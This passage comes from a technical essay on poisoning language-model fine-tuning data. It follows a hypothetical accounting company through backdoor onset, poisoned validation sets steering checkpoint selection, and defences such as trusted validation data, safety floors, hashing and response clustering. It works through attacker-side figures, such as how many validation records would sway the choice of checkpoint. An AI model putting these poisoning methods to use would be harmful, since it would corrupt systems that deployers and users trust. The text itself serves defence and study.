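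Their fitted equation gives a rough idea of the timing in the accounting company's first stage. They held the learning rate constant in these runs, so a partly completed run is equivalent to a full run on the records used so far. Suppose the 50,000 training records include 100 poisoned ones, spread evenly, and an equal number of matching refusals. With batches of 16, the invented validation scores from above would accompany these estimated ASRs:

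| Updates | Poisoned examples used so far | Validation score | Estimated ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 | 71.0 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 75.2 | 80% |
| 1,500 | 48 | 77.1 | 85% |
| 2,000 | 64 | 78.0 | 86% |
| 2,500 | 80 | 77.6 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 96 | 77.9 | 86% |

The backdoor is nearly complete by update 1,000, while the validation score is still rising. Stopping at update 500 would result in a validation score seven points lower and still leave an attack success rate of 38 per cent.

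### Sudden onset

A backdoor can also stay invisible for much of a training run and then appear abruptly, as Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and training moves its word probabilities towards a teacher model's. The researchers planted a backdoor in the teacher that made it refuse to respond when an image contained a subtle pattern. They then put that pattern in some of the student's training images but gave the student no refusals to copy.

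In one pair of Qwen models, with the pattern in 15 per cent of the images, the student's ASR started low, then climbed to nearly 100 per cent within 300 updates. Fu and colleagues attribute the jump to feedback. The student rarely refuses at first, so the teacher's preference for refusing has little effect. As the student writes more refusals, the teacher's probabilities reinforce them, which makes further refusals more likely.

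Suppose the chance of a refusal starts at 0.01 per cent and doubles every 20 updates. It would be about 0.3 per cent after 100 updates and 10 per cent after 200. Someone who knew the trigger and tried it on 100 images at update 100 would probably see no refusals and could wrongly conclude that the student was safe.

The timing also varied between runs. With 7.5 per cent of the images triggered, three runs of another Qwen pair had an average ASR of 66.5 per cent after 400 updates, with a standard deviation of 57.6. Two runs close to 100 per cent and one close to zero would produce those figures. Caption quality on clean images did not reveal the attack. The average score was 1.582 both at low poison rates, where ASR was zero, and at a poison rate of 10 per cent, where ASR was 99.7 per cent.

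This attack requires a poisoned teacher and a much larger share of triggered inputs than the attacks on SFT described earlier, so its thresholds don't apply to the accounting company. But it shows that a low ASR at one checkpoint is weak evidence about the ASR at the next.

More training can also weaken a backdoor. *BadLingual* (2025) used the language of the prompt as the trigger and found that too much training made the backdoor work less well on new tasks. The decline may have begun before 500 updates for French but only after 2,000 for German and Italian. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a checkpoint was saved before or after such a decline began.

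### Damage that appears without a trigger

Clean validation data is much more useful against an attack meant to lower overall quality, because the damage affects the validation inputs. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on 25 poisoned versions of the same dataset. With one well-known attack, accuracy on clean images peaked at 57.3 per cent and fell to 8.15 per cent after 100 passes, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten classes. Stopping after the eighth pass preserved much of the accuracy that the attack would otherwise have destroyed.

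The researchers call this a passive defence because an owner who keeps the best checkpoint benefits without suspecting an attack. It works less well against poison that the model learns quickly. With a pattern of four coloured patches, accuracy never rose above 24.5 per cent, so there was no good checkpoint to keep. The attackers altered all the training images, and the peak was visible only because the images used for scoring were clean.

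Emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects, also appears without a trigger. A task score may not reveal it, but a separate test can. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They tested alignment at about eight checkpoints in a run of about 40 updates. In seven runs, the model became significantly more misaligned than a control model trained on secure code.

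At the last checkpoint before the difference became significant in each of those runs, the model had acquired on average 93 per cent of the skill it would gain from the training. The figure was at least 90 per cent in five of the seven runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that early stopping can usually prevent emergent misalignment with little loss of the skill being trained.

The skill they measured, though, was writing insecure code. For a company that wanted secure code, a model with 93 per cent of this skill would already be badly damaged. The experiment shows that broad misalignment can lag behind the narrow bad behaviour that causes it, but not that a model learns honest work before it learns from poisoned data.

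Their results with reckless medical advice were less encouraging. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 38.6 per cent of the task learning, and no checkpoint had both 90 per cent of the skill and unimpaired alignment. Ordinary safety loss can also happen very early. In the summarising experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues, most of the loss happened within ten updates, so stopping hundreds of updates sooner would have made little difference.

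A company can add plain harmful requests and alignment questions to its trusted validation set, but it needs to repeat these tests at every checkpoint. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining the model's internal features suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with further training. Rao and colleagues looked for an earlier warning in gradient size and the direction of the LoRA weights, but neither consistently predicted when misalignment would begin.

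### Early stopping without knowledge of an attack

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no good criterion for when to stop, because the owner can't measure the attack's success. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* likewise says that the owner would have to make a "judgment call" about how much accuracy to give up.

Their measurements show what that call involves. Let *p* be the probability that the dataset contains such an attack, *H* the harm from a backdoor that always works, and *c* the cost of losing one per cent of validation accuracy. If harm is proportional to ASR, stopping after two passes instead of ten is worthwhile when

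$$p\,H\,(0.928 - 0.214) > 4.5\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p\,H > 6.3\,c$$

With a one per cent chance of poisoning, the harm would have to be at least 630 times as bad as losing one per cent of accuracy. The company might be able to estimate *c*, but it has little basis for estimating *p* or *H*.

Assuming that harm is proportional to ASR overstates the benefit of early stopping, because an attacker who wants one answer about invoice fraud can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 21.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 91 per cent.

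A simpler policy is to keep the earliest checkpoint whose score is within a fixed margin of the best. The company could apply it without knowing about an attack. With a margin of one point, the company would keep the checkpoint from update 1,500 instead of the one from update 2,000, but the estimated ASR would fall only from 86 to 85 per cent. A margin wide enough to select the checkpoint from update 500 would make the assistant noticeably worse.

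Stopping once the validation score levels off is still sensible, because further passes gain little and may strengthen a backdoor. A shorter first stage might also leave a backdoor that later clean training removes more easily, since Zhan and colleagues found that firmly learned backdoors survived clean SFT much better than weak ones. None of these experiments tested a shortened first stage followed by clean training, so the company has no basis for treating an early checkpoint as free of backdoors, however good its clean validation score.

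## Choosing a checkpoint when the validation data are poisoned

When a company splits an untrusted dataset at random, the validation set has about the same poison rate as the training set. A checkpoint that has learned the backdoor predicts the poisoned validation records better than one that hasn't, which improves its validation score. The usual practice of choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score can therefore favour the one with the stronger backdoor.

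### How much poison changes the choice

A short derivation shows when this happens. It is arithmetic about averages, not an experimental result. Suppose a fraction *r* of the validation records is poisoned, and the company keeps the checkpoint with the lowest average loss:

$$V = (1-r)\,L_{\text{clean}} + r\,L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

Compare an early checkpoint with a late one. Let the late one be worse by *c* on clean records and better by *p* on poisoned ones. Moving from the early checkpoint to the late one adds (1 − *r*)*c* to the average loss and takes away *rp*, so the late checkpoint wins when

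$$r > \frac{c}{c+p}$$

With invented but plausible losses, the threshold is 0.02/3.82, or about 0.52 per cent:

| Checkpoint | Clean loss | Poisoned loss | Average with 5 poisoned records in 1,000 | Average with 6 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.0150 | 1.0180 |
| Late | 1.02 | 0.2 | 1.0159 | 1.0151 |

Six poisoned records in 1,000 are enough to reverse the choice of checkpoint. The threshold is low because the loss on clean records hardly changes near its minimum, while the loss on poisoned records changes much more when the model learns the backdoor.

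This effect depends on the poison rate, whereas installing a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. According to Souly and colleagues' fitted equation, about 33 poisoned examples among the company's 50,000 records, or 0.07 per cent, would install a backdoor. At that rate, the poison could change the choice only in a near-tie, where the late checkpoint's clean loss is worse by less than 0.0025. The poison has no effect on the choice if the backdoor is already complete at both checkpoints, because *p* is then close to zero.

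A random validation set can also exceed the threshold by chance. If 250 of the 50,000 records are poisoned, the rate is 0.5 per cent, just below the threshold. A set of 2,500 would contain 12 or 13 poisoned records on average, but more than a third of random splits would contain at least 14, enough to reverse the choice. Small validation sets are riskier still. At a poison rate of 0.2 per cent, a random set of 100 records has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one poisoned record, which is enough to exceed the threshold.

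In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, about 2 per cent of the training examples were poisoned. Validation accuracy was 4.5 points higher after ten passes through the data than after two, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 71.4 points higher. If the validation set had contained the same share of poison, and the model had responded to it as it did to the test texts used to measure ASR, the ten-pass model's lead in validation accuracy would have been about 5.8 points. Selecting by validation accuracy would favour the ten-pass model either way, but the poison would exaggerate the accuracy lost by stopping early.

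### Token counts, accuracy and noise

The threshold depends on how the company calculates the score. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied checkpoint selection in small fine-tuning runs without poisoning. Their validation loss adds up the losses of all response tokens and divides by the number of tokens. Long answers therefore count for more than short ones, and *r* becomes the poisoned share of tokens. If clean answers have 100 tokens each and the example's losses are averages per token, the number of poisoned records needed in a set of 1,000 varies widely:

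| Length of each poisoned answer | Poisoned records needed |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 345 |
| 100 tokens | 6 |
| 400 tokens | 2 |

Poisoned records with one-word answers, such as the "Sure" responses that Tan and colleagues used, would hardly affect a score averaged over all tokens, but a single very long answer could affect it substantially. If 999 answers had 100 tokens each and one had 10,000, the long answer would contain about nine per cent of all the tokens. Chang and colleagues used a window of 512 tokens per record, which limits the influence of long answers. Averaging within each record first would give every record the same weight.

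Accuracy has a similar threshold if the company counts an answer as correct when it matches the recorded one. Suppose accuracy on clean records falls from 78.0 to 77.5 per cent between two checkpoints, while the share of poisoned records that the model answers in the attacker's way rises from 5 to 95 per cent. The later checkpoint then scores higher if more than 0.55 per cent of the records are poisoned. A person or another model could instead grade the answers without seeing the recorded ones. A checkpoint would then get credit for the attacker's answer only if the grader marked it correct.

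Random variation makes the threshold uncertain. If the difference between the two checkpoints' losses has a standard deviation of 0.3 across records, chance would typically shift the value of *c* measured on 1,000 clean records by about 0.01. Anywhere from three to eight poisoned records might then reverse the choice.

Checkpoint selection can be unreliable even with clean data. Chang and colleagues chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of their test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other half. Because the choice already depends so much on luck, a small amount of poisoned data can easily change it.

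### Random errors are less dangerous than planted ones

Validation data with many wrong answers can still identify the best checkpoint, provided that the errors are random. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, proved this for classifiers. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, and every wrong label is equally likely, then with *k* classes

$$\text{measured error} = \text{true error}\times\left(1-\frac{k\eta}{k-1}\right)+\eta$$

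With ten classes and 40 per cent of the labels wrong, true error rates of 10 and 12 per cent are measured as 45.6 and 46.7 per cent. The better model still has the lower measured error, but the gap is smaller, so the company needs more records to detect it.

The proof requires the correct label to remain the most common for every kind of input. A backdoor breaks this condition because most inputs that contain the trigger have the attacker's label. Toner and Storkey warn that early stopping is unlikely to correct a systematic error that the training and validation data share, though it also worked in their image experiments with some less regular kinds of mislabelling.

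The closest test on a language model also used random errors. Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model to write code. Their method first trains a helper model and keeps its checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The helper then selects extra training data that protect the final model's general abilities. To test how much the validation data mattered, they replaced 20 or 40 per cent of the validation answers with answers to other prompts:

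| Validation set | Overlap with the original data selection | Final coding score | Final general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 44.4 | 42.5 |
| 20% wrong answers | 72% | 44.1 | 41.7 |
| 40% wrong answers | 58% | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Different prompt template | 64% | 43.7 | 41.2 |

The scores fell only slightly, even though the helper selected quite different data. But the wrong answers followed no pattern and appeared only in the validation set, so no checkpoint could have learned to reproduce them. A backdoor in the training data teaches the model exactly the answers that the poisoned validation records contain, so the experiment gives no reason to expect similar resistance to a backdoor.

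Zhang and colleagues also give a standard guarantee for checkpoint selection. If the validation loss is within ε of the true loss at every checkpoint, the chosen checkpoint's true loss is at most 2ε above the best available. In the first example, six in 1,000 records are poisoned and ε is 0.018, so the chosen checkpoint's clean loss can be at most 0.036 above the best, and the actual difference is 0.02. The guarantee covers only clean loss, so the company could get nearly the best available performance on accounting questions and still choose the checkpoint with the backdoor.

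### An attacker who can write only validation records

If the training data are clean and the attacker can write only to the validation file, the attacker can influence only which checkpoint is selected. If none of the checkpoints responds to a trigger, no validation record can create a backdoor.

The attacker can still do harm by influencing which checkpoint is chosen. Validation records written in the style of the starting model favour a checkpoint that has learned too little of the task. Near-copies of training records favour one that has memorised the training data. Harmful requests paired with helpful answers favour one that has become less likely to refuse such requests.

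The table uses the company's invented validation scores from the previous section to estimate how many records this might take. It assumes that the validation set has 2,500 records and is scored by accuracy. It also assumes the best case for the attacker, in which the checkpoint the attacker wants chosen gets all the attacker's records right and the others get them all wrong.

| Checkpoint the attacker wants | Score on ordinary records | Attacker's records needed |
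|---|---|---|
| Update 500 | 71.0 | 164 |
| Update 1,000 | 75.2 | 69 |
| Update 1,500 | 77.1 | 23 |
| Update 2,000 | 78.0 | 0 |
| Update 2,500 | 77.6 | 10 |
| Update 3,000 | 77.9 | 3 |

Neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers to most prompts, so a real attacker would need more records than this. The attacker also couldn't see the company's checkpoints and would have to guess how they behave, perhaps by running similar training on the same public model and dataset.

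The attacker can also exploit early stopping. With a patience of two, training ends if the checkpoints at updates 1,000 and 1,500 both score below the one at update 500. Training then never reaches the better checkpoint at update 2,000, so the attacker has to beat a score of only 77.1 and needs 144 records instead of 164.

In a sequential pipeline, choosing a bad checkpoint also affects later training, because DPO starts from that checkpoint and penalises drift from it. The company's preference pairs about accounting would do little to restore refusals the model had lost.

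### Choosing training settings with poisoned scores

Companies also use validation scores to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. If the company tries three learning rates and two batch sizes, its first stage produces 42 checkpoints instead of seven. This helps an attacker who can influence the choice, because the least safe of 42 checkpoints is probably less safe than the least safe of seven.

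These settings can greatly affect safety, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues found with refusals. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced the attack success rate from 92.8 to 29.9 per cent, but also reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.0 per cent. A clean validation set would therefore already favour the higher learning rate, and adding poisoned records would increase its advantage.

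A lower learning rate isn't always safer, however, so a company can't protect its tuning simply by always choosing the lower one. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studied training shared among many participants and found that four backdoor attacks worked less well at higher learning rates. Honest participants in that setting train on clean data, so larger steps may help them override the attacker's changes.

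The best evidence on tuning under attack comes from Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They tuned regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits how much a few training records can change a model. Their attacker knew the training method, the data and even the validation set, but could alter only the training data. They wrote the contest as

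$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{D_p}\; L\big(D_{\text{val}},\, w^{*}\big), \qquad w^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\left[L\big(D_{\text{train}} \cup D_p,\, w\big) + \frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right]$$

The owner trains the weights *w* on clean data plus the attacker's records *D*ₚ. The owner adjusts λ, the strength of the penalty, to lower the loss on a trusted validation set, while the attacker adjusts *D*ₚ to raise that loss.

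The team tested simple linear classifiers and small neural networks on pairs of image classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Each training set had 5,000 images, up to 35 per cent of them poisoned, and each validation set had 500 or 1,000 trusted images. With the linear classifiers, the error rose sharply if the model had no penalty or one tuned on clean data before the attack. A very strong fixed penalty limited the damage but made the model worse when there was no attack. Tuning the penalty strength, λ, on the trusted data gave good results with and without an attack. The chosen penalty grew as the team added poison, then levelled off.

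Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation does not provide this protection, because it validates on each part of one dataset in turn. If the dataset contains poison, every part is likely to contain some.

Their result doesn't extend to backdoors. The attacker in these experiments wanted to raise the overall error, which a trusted validation set reveals. A backdoor might not raise that error, in which case the validation score would give no reason to choose a stronger penalty. The models were also tiny, and the team didn't poison the validation data.

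With the tuned penalty, two of the three image tasks had lower test error when the trusted validation set was smaller. The attacker could see the validation images, so a larger set also helped them create poison that would work on new images. The company should therefore keep its validation records private as well as clean.

### Manipulated scores in federated learning

Researchers have tested dishonest validation directly in federated learning, where clients train a shared model on their own data and send only their weight changes, or updates, to a server. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) uses clients' private data to check one another's updates. It scores each update by how much the update raises accuracy on another client's validation data. A malicious client can therefore send a harmful update and also supply validation data that make good updates look bad.

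To limit this, a committee of randomly chosen clients supplies the validation data for each update. If there are *m* malicious clients, the committee has 2*m* + 1 members, so most members are honest. The system removes each update's *m*/2 highest and *m*/2 lowest scores and averages the rest. It then leaves out the updates with the lowest averages.

The strongest possible manipulation is to give every malicious update a score of 1 and every honest one a score of −1. Choi and colleagues proved that no other false scores would let the attacker do more damage. They gave the attacker this power directly, without requiring validation data that would produce such scores, and also let the attacker adapt the harmful updates to each defence. With ten malicious clients among 100, the final accuracies were:

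| Image task | SLVR under attack | Best other defence under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.2% | 79.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 85.5% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 73.5% | 29.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the same system reached 77 to 78 per cent under simpler attacks, so the strongest attack cost it only about four points.

An honest majority doesn't guarantee this protection. With ten malicious clients, a committee has 21 members, and the system removes five scores from each end. If all ten malicious clients sat on one committee, five of their extreme scores would remain among the eleven that are averaged. A random committee has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including more than five malicious clients. The median would be safer in the worst case, because ten false scores out of 21 can't push it outside the range of the honest ones.

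These experiments measured attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors, but they suggest that a company with many independent data suppliers should score each checkpoint separately on each supplier's records and take the median. An attacker could then distort a few suppliers' scores without controlling which checkpoint is chosen. A company with two suppliers can't use this defence because it has no reliable majority.

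### The experiment that is still missing

There appears to be no published experiment that poisons a language model's validation data, uses them to choose a checkpoint and then measures the backdoor in the chosen model, although the necessary methods exist. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes language models that researchers tested every 500 training steps on separate clean and poisoned validation data. Its scaling plots use only the clean results, but recording both would show how *c* and *p* change during training. Chang and colleagues repeated the checkpoint choice on the same finished runs with hundreds of different validation subsets.

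A useful experiment would combine the two. Researchers would fine-tune a trusted base model with a known backdoor, save checkpoints often, and measure each one's clean loss, poisoned loss, refusals and ASR. They could then simulate thousands of validation sets with different poison rates. Validation records don't affect the weights, so none of these simulations would require more training. The main result would be

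$$\Delta = \text{ASR(chosen with poisoned validation)} - \text{ASR(chosen with clean validation)}$$

This difference might be small if the backdoor usually forms well before the best validation score. Repeating the runs with several learning rates would show whether tuning makes the difference larger. Runs with clean training data would measure how an attacker who poisons only the validation data can affect refusals. To find out whether the choice of checkpoint matters in a sequential pipeline, the researchers would also need to put the checkpoints chosen with clean and with poisoned validation data through the same clean preference stage.

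### Trusted validation data

The most direct remedy is a trusted validation set. In the example, the company's accountants could write the prompts and answers. This removes the advantage that poisoned records give a backdoored checkpoint, and an attacker who can write only to the untrusted dataset cannot alter the validation set. Writing the examples takes staff time, but the set may not need to be large. In Chang and colleagues' mathematical runs, increasing the validation set from 32 to about 310 examples improved the chosen model's accuracy by only 0.32 points. In their runs on commonsense questions, an increase from 32 to 1,024 examples improved it by 0.87 points.

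The trusted records need to resemble the company's real task. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the prompt template of their validation set, the final scores fell by about as much as when 20 to 40 per cent of its answers were wrong. If the company chooses a checkpoint using a trusted set of tidy textbook questions, it might get a poor assistant for customers who write in fragments.

Validation data filtered from the untrusted dataset are a weak substitute for data from a separate source. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences for image models that rely on a supposedly clean set of images. One detector caught 99.95 per cent of poisoned images when its reference set of 100 was clean, but only 3.11 per cent when one of the 100 was poisoned. Another defence, which removes backdoors, left an attack success rate of 12.6 per cent when its set of 1,000 was clean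 and 81.8 per cent when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned.

Neither people nor existing software could pick out a subset clean enough for these defences. People often noticed wrong labels, but did little better than chance when the attacker had altered only the images. Zeng and colleagues developed a method that found fully clean subsets under many attacks on image datasets, but that doesn't show it would work on instruction data. *SAGE* (2026) uses a small number of examples verified as clean or poisoned instead of a perfectly clean set, so the defender must already have examples of the poison.

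A trusted validation set prevents the attacker from steering the choice of checkpoint, but the company can still choose a backdoored one if the training data were poisoned.

### Safer selection rules

If the company has to use some untrusted validation records, it should look at the scores for each source separately. Suppose the six poisoned records in the first example all came from one supplier of 100 records. Between the early and late checkpoints, that supplier's average loss would fall from 1.18 to 0.97, while the loss on every other source would rise slightly. The overall average would not show this difference. Separate scores take little computation, but each source needs enough records for a stable score. A difference between sources can also have a harmless cause, such as an unusual format that takes longer to learn. An attacker could avoid creating a difference by spreading the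 poison evenly across sources.

A safety floor protects against choosing a checkpoint that has lost too many refusals. The company first tests every checkpoint on trusted harmful requests and discards any that refuse less often than a fixed minimum. Only then does it compare quality:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t:\,S(t)\,\ge\,s_{\min}} V(t)$$

Here *S* is the refusal rate on the trusted requests and *s*(min) is the minimum allowed. Suppose the six checkpoints refuse 99, 98, 97, 91, 90 and 84 per cent of harmful requests, and *s*(min) is 95 per cent. The company would keep the checkpoint from update 1,500, which has a validation score of 77.1, instead of the one from update 2,000, which has 78.0. Adding safety and quality into a single score would be a weaker safeguard, because poisoned quality records could then more than offset a drop in refusals.

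In this example, the floor lowers the chosen checkpoint's score by 0.9 points, and running safety tests at every checkpoint takes time. A test with too few requests may also reject a good checkpoint or accept a bad one by chance. If every checkpoint falls below the floor, the company has to change the training or the data rather than lower the floor to save the run. Like a trusted validation set, the floor misses a backdoor unless the test requests happen to contain the trigger.

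The company could also decide before training how many updates to run and keep the final checkpoint, so that validation records can't influence the choice. Evidence from Chang and colleagues suggests that this often loses little accuracy. In one analysis of 81 runs, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy was 0.01 points worse than the final one on new questions, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.27 to 0.24. In the original 75 runs, choosing by validation loss did 0.76 points worse than keeping the final checkpoint.

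Zhang and colleagues found more benefit from selection. In all five of their additional comparisons, the helper checkpoint with the lowest validation loss led to a better final model than two alternatives, usually by 0.4 to 1.4 points. They ran each comparison only once. Both studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters. A fixed stopping point could do more harm when training is longer.

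Stopping after a fixed number of updates doesn't protect against poisoned training data, and training continues even if refusals fall sharply partway through. If the company copies the number from an earlier run that it tuned on poisoned validation data, whoever poisoned that data also influences when the new run stops.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) offers an alternative that needs no validation data. The method tracks how the model's predictions on its training records change, and tries to stop training when the model moves from fitting mostly correct examples to fitting mislabelled ones. However, it relies on training records that the attacker may have written. It also assumes that the model learns correct examples first, so it would stop too late if the model learned the backdoor early.

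## Screening training data before a stage begins

Besides keeping a trusted validation set, the accounting company has to screen each dataset before training on it. The easiest checks cover where the records came from and don't require a model.

### Provenance, versions and hashes

For every record, the company should store who supplied it, when it arrived and which version of the dataset it belongs to. If the preference vendor later finds that one annotator swapped labels on purpose, the company can then remove that annotator's pairs instead of throwing out all 20,000.

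Public datasets can change after release, so the company should download one fixed version, keep its own copy and train only from that copy, which is known as pinning. It should also compute a SHA-256 hash of each file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so if the hash still matches when training starts, nobody has altered the file since the company checked it. The company should store the hashes separately from the files, because an attacker who can replace both leaves no mismatch.

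Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content from there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and change what later users download, without altering the list itself. In 2022 they examined ten datasets of online images and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

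The remedy is to publish a hash of every item along with its address. Six of the ten datasets now follow the team's recommended checks. But the hash check also rejects items with harmless changes, such as a picture that a website has resized, so users who enforce it strictly lose some good data.

Pinning a dataset to a fixed version can also preserve poisoned data. Wikipedia's official snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before it was copied. The snapshot would keep the edit even if an editor undid it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues recommend copying pages in random order, or waiting long enough for trusted moderators to undo bad edits before the snapshot becomes final.

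A hash can reveal changes only to the file it was computed from. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, published hashes for every file in their own release but had not kept a record of the exact revision of three models they used. They identify those models by the hashes of a settings file and a small file that lists where the weights are stored. Neither file contains the weights, so altered weights would pass the check. Similarly, a hash of a dataset's index would not reveal changes to the data itself.

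Checking a dataset's hash detects only changes made after the hash was computed. If a contributor poisoned a public instruction dataset before its release, every copy will still match the published hash.

### Grouping similar responses

Reading a random sample is unlikely to find a small attack. According to the equation fitted by Souly and colleagues, about 33 poisoned records among the company's 50,000 might be enough to install a backdoor. Someone would have to read about 4,500 records for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one poisoned record, and would then have to recognise it.

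Anomaly filters instead look for records that differ from the rest in some measurable way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that attackers can vary the trigger but often want the same output every time. In their tests, the poisoned answers included a fixed sentence such as "Get out of my way!" The method looks for this repetition in four steps:

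1. A small reference model for the same task answers every prompt in the dataset.
2. The program splits each recorded response into sentences and calculates what share of each sentence's two-word sequences also appear in the reference answer. The record's score is that of its worst sentence, so one planted sentence can't hide in a long, otherwise normal answer. Records below 10 per cent are suspicious.
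3. The program turns each suspicious response into a list of word weights using TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency.
4. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts these lists into groups. The method keeps the group whose members differ most from one another and discards the others as poison.

In its basic form, the TF-IDF weight of a word *w* in a response *d* is

$$\text{weight}(w,d) = \text{count of } w \text{ in } d \times \ln\frac{N}{N_w}$$

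where *N* is the number of responses and *N*(*w*) is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every response gets a weight of zero, while one that appears in a tenth of them gets 2.3 per occurrence. The words of a planted sentence therefore give all the poisoned responses the same few large weights, which draws them together.

The reference model makes the grouping more reliable. In a test with 10,000 translations, of which 1 per cent were poisoned, the second step kept all the poisoned records and about 15 per cent of the clean ones. That raised the poisoned share to about 6 per cent before grouping began. Without the reference model, grouping discarded 23 to 44 per cent of the clean records at this poison rate.

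Chen and colleagues tested the method on two sets of Chinese–English translations and one of questions and answers, with rare words, word combinations and sentence structures as triggers. In their main tests it caught 95.9 to 99.8 per cent of the poisoned records and discarded no clean ones, to the nearest tenth of a per cent. Llama-2 models fine-tuned on the filtered data had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, compared with 80 to 99 per cent without a filter. These are the results for rare-word triggers in the question-answering data:

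| Method | Poison caught | Clean records wrongly flagged | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Flagging words that make a prompt read oddly | 100% | 58.7% | 0% |
| Translating prompts into another language and back | 38.8% of triggers removed | None; it rewrites every prompt | 98.7% |
| Comparing a poisoned model's answers before and after rewriting | 61.5% | 74.2% | 94.0% |
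| Grouping records by their gradients | 100% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Reference model, then grouping responses | 96.1% | 0% | 0% |

For a backdoor, the number of poisoned records that get through matters more than the percentage caught. In one test at a 1 per cent poison rate, the method caught only 65.4 per cent of the poisoned records. At that rate, with 100 poisoned records among 10,000, about 35 get through, and by the fitted equation about 32 are enough for an ASR of 80 per cent. The equation was fitted to a different backdoor, so the comparison is rough.

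The method also discards good records when there is no attack, because it treats every group except the most varied one as poison. On unpoisoned data it removed 0.04 per cent of one translation set, 4.74 per cent of the other and 9.42 per cent of the question-answering set. At the highest rate, the company would lose about 4,700 of its 50,000 records. Refusals, which help to keep the assistant safe, tend to use the same few phrases, so the filter could remove them disproportionately. Anyone who uses it should look at what each discarded group contains before deleting it.

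This screening method depends on the poisoned responses sharing wording. Identical "Sure" replies, as in the attack that Tan and colleagues studied, should form an obvious group, but detailed harmful answers to hundreds of different requests have much less in common. The first step also works best when there is roughly one right answer, as in translation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers, which a support assistant often gives, are harder to compare.

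The company's preference pairs need another check, because if an annotator swaps the preferred and rejected answers, both texts may still look ordinary. Trusted staff could judge a random sample again without seeing the vendor's labels. If 1.5 per cent of the 20,000 pairs are swapped, a sample of 200 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Honest people also disagree about which answer is better, so the company should look for an annotator whose labels conflict with the staff's unusually often, especially on safety questions.

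### Filtering by training loss

An older approach screens records by their training loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded response a low probability. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* removed records with a high loss, but this gave only moderate protection and lowered the model's accuracy. Li, Koren and colleagues found that image classifiers learned poison very quickly, so they isolated the records whose loss was lowest early in training.

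The toy model of a backdoor from earlier shows how both patterns can occur in one run. It gives these losses for a poisoned record and for the matching refusal:

| Pairs of examples seen | Loss on a poisoned record | Loss on a refusal without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Before training, the poisoned record stands out by its loss. By the end of training, its loss is slightly lower than the refusal's, so a filter that removes high-loss records would keep it.

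The company should therefore calculate the loss with its trusted base model before training it on the suspect data. This works best if the model already refuses harmful requests. For a raw pretrained model, a harmful answer may be at least as likely as a refusal, so its loss would be little help in finding poisoned examples. Even with a suitable model, a correct answer about an obscure tax rule can have a higher loss than a fluent poisoned one. Chen and colleagues argue that filters based on a poisoned classifier's probabilities don't suit models that write text. None of the four methods they compared with theirs was a loss filter, so we can't tell from their results which approach catches more poisoned examples.

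### Why selecting for quality is not a security filter

Many teams also use a selector, a program that scores every record for its value in training and keeps only the best. This saves computing time and often improves the model. But if poisoned records score well, the selector may keep them while removing other data.

Ren and colleagues studied a dishonest supplier who tailors harmful records to the selector's preferences. They measured the result with an enrichment ratio:

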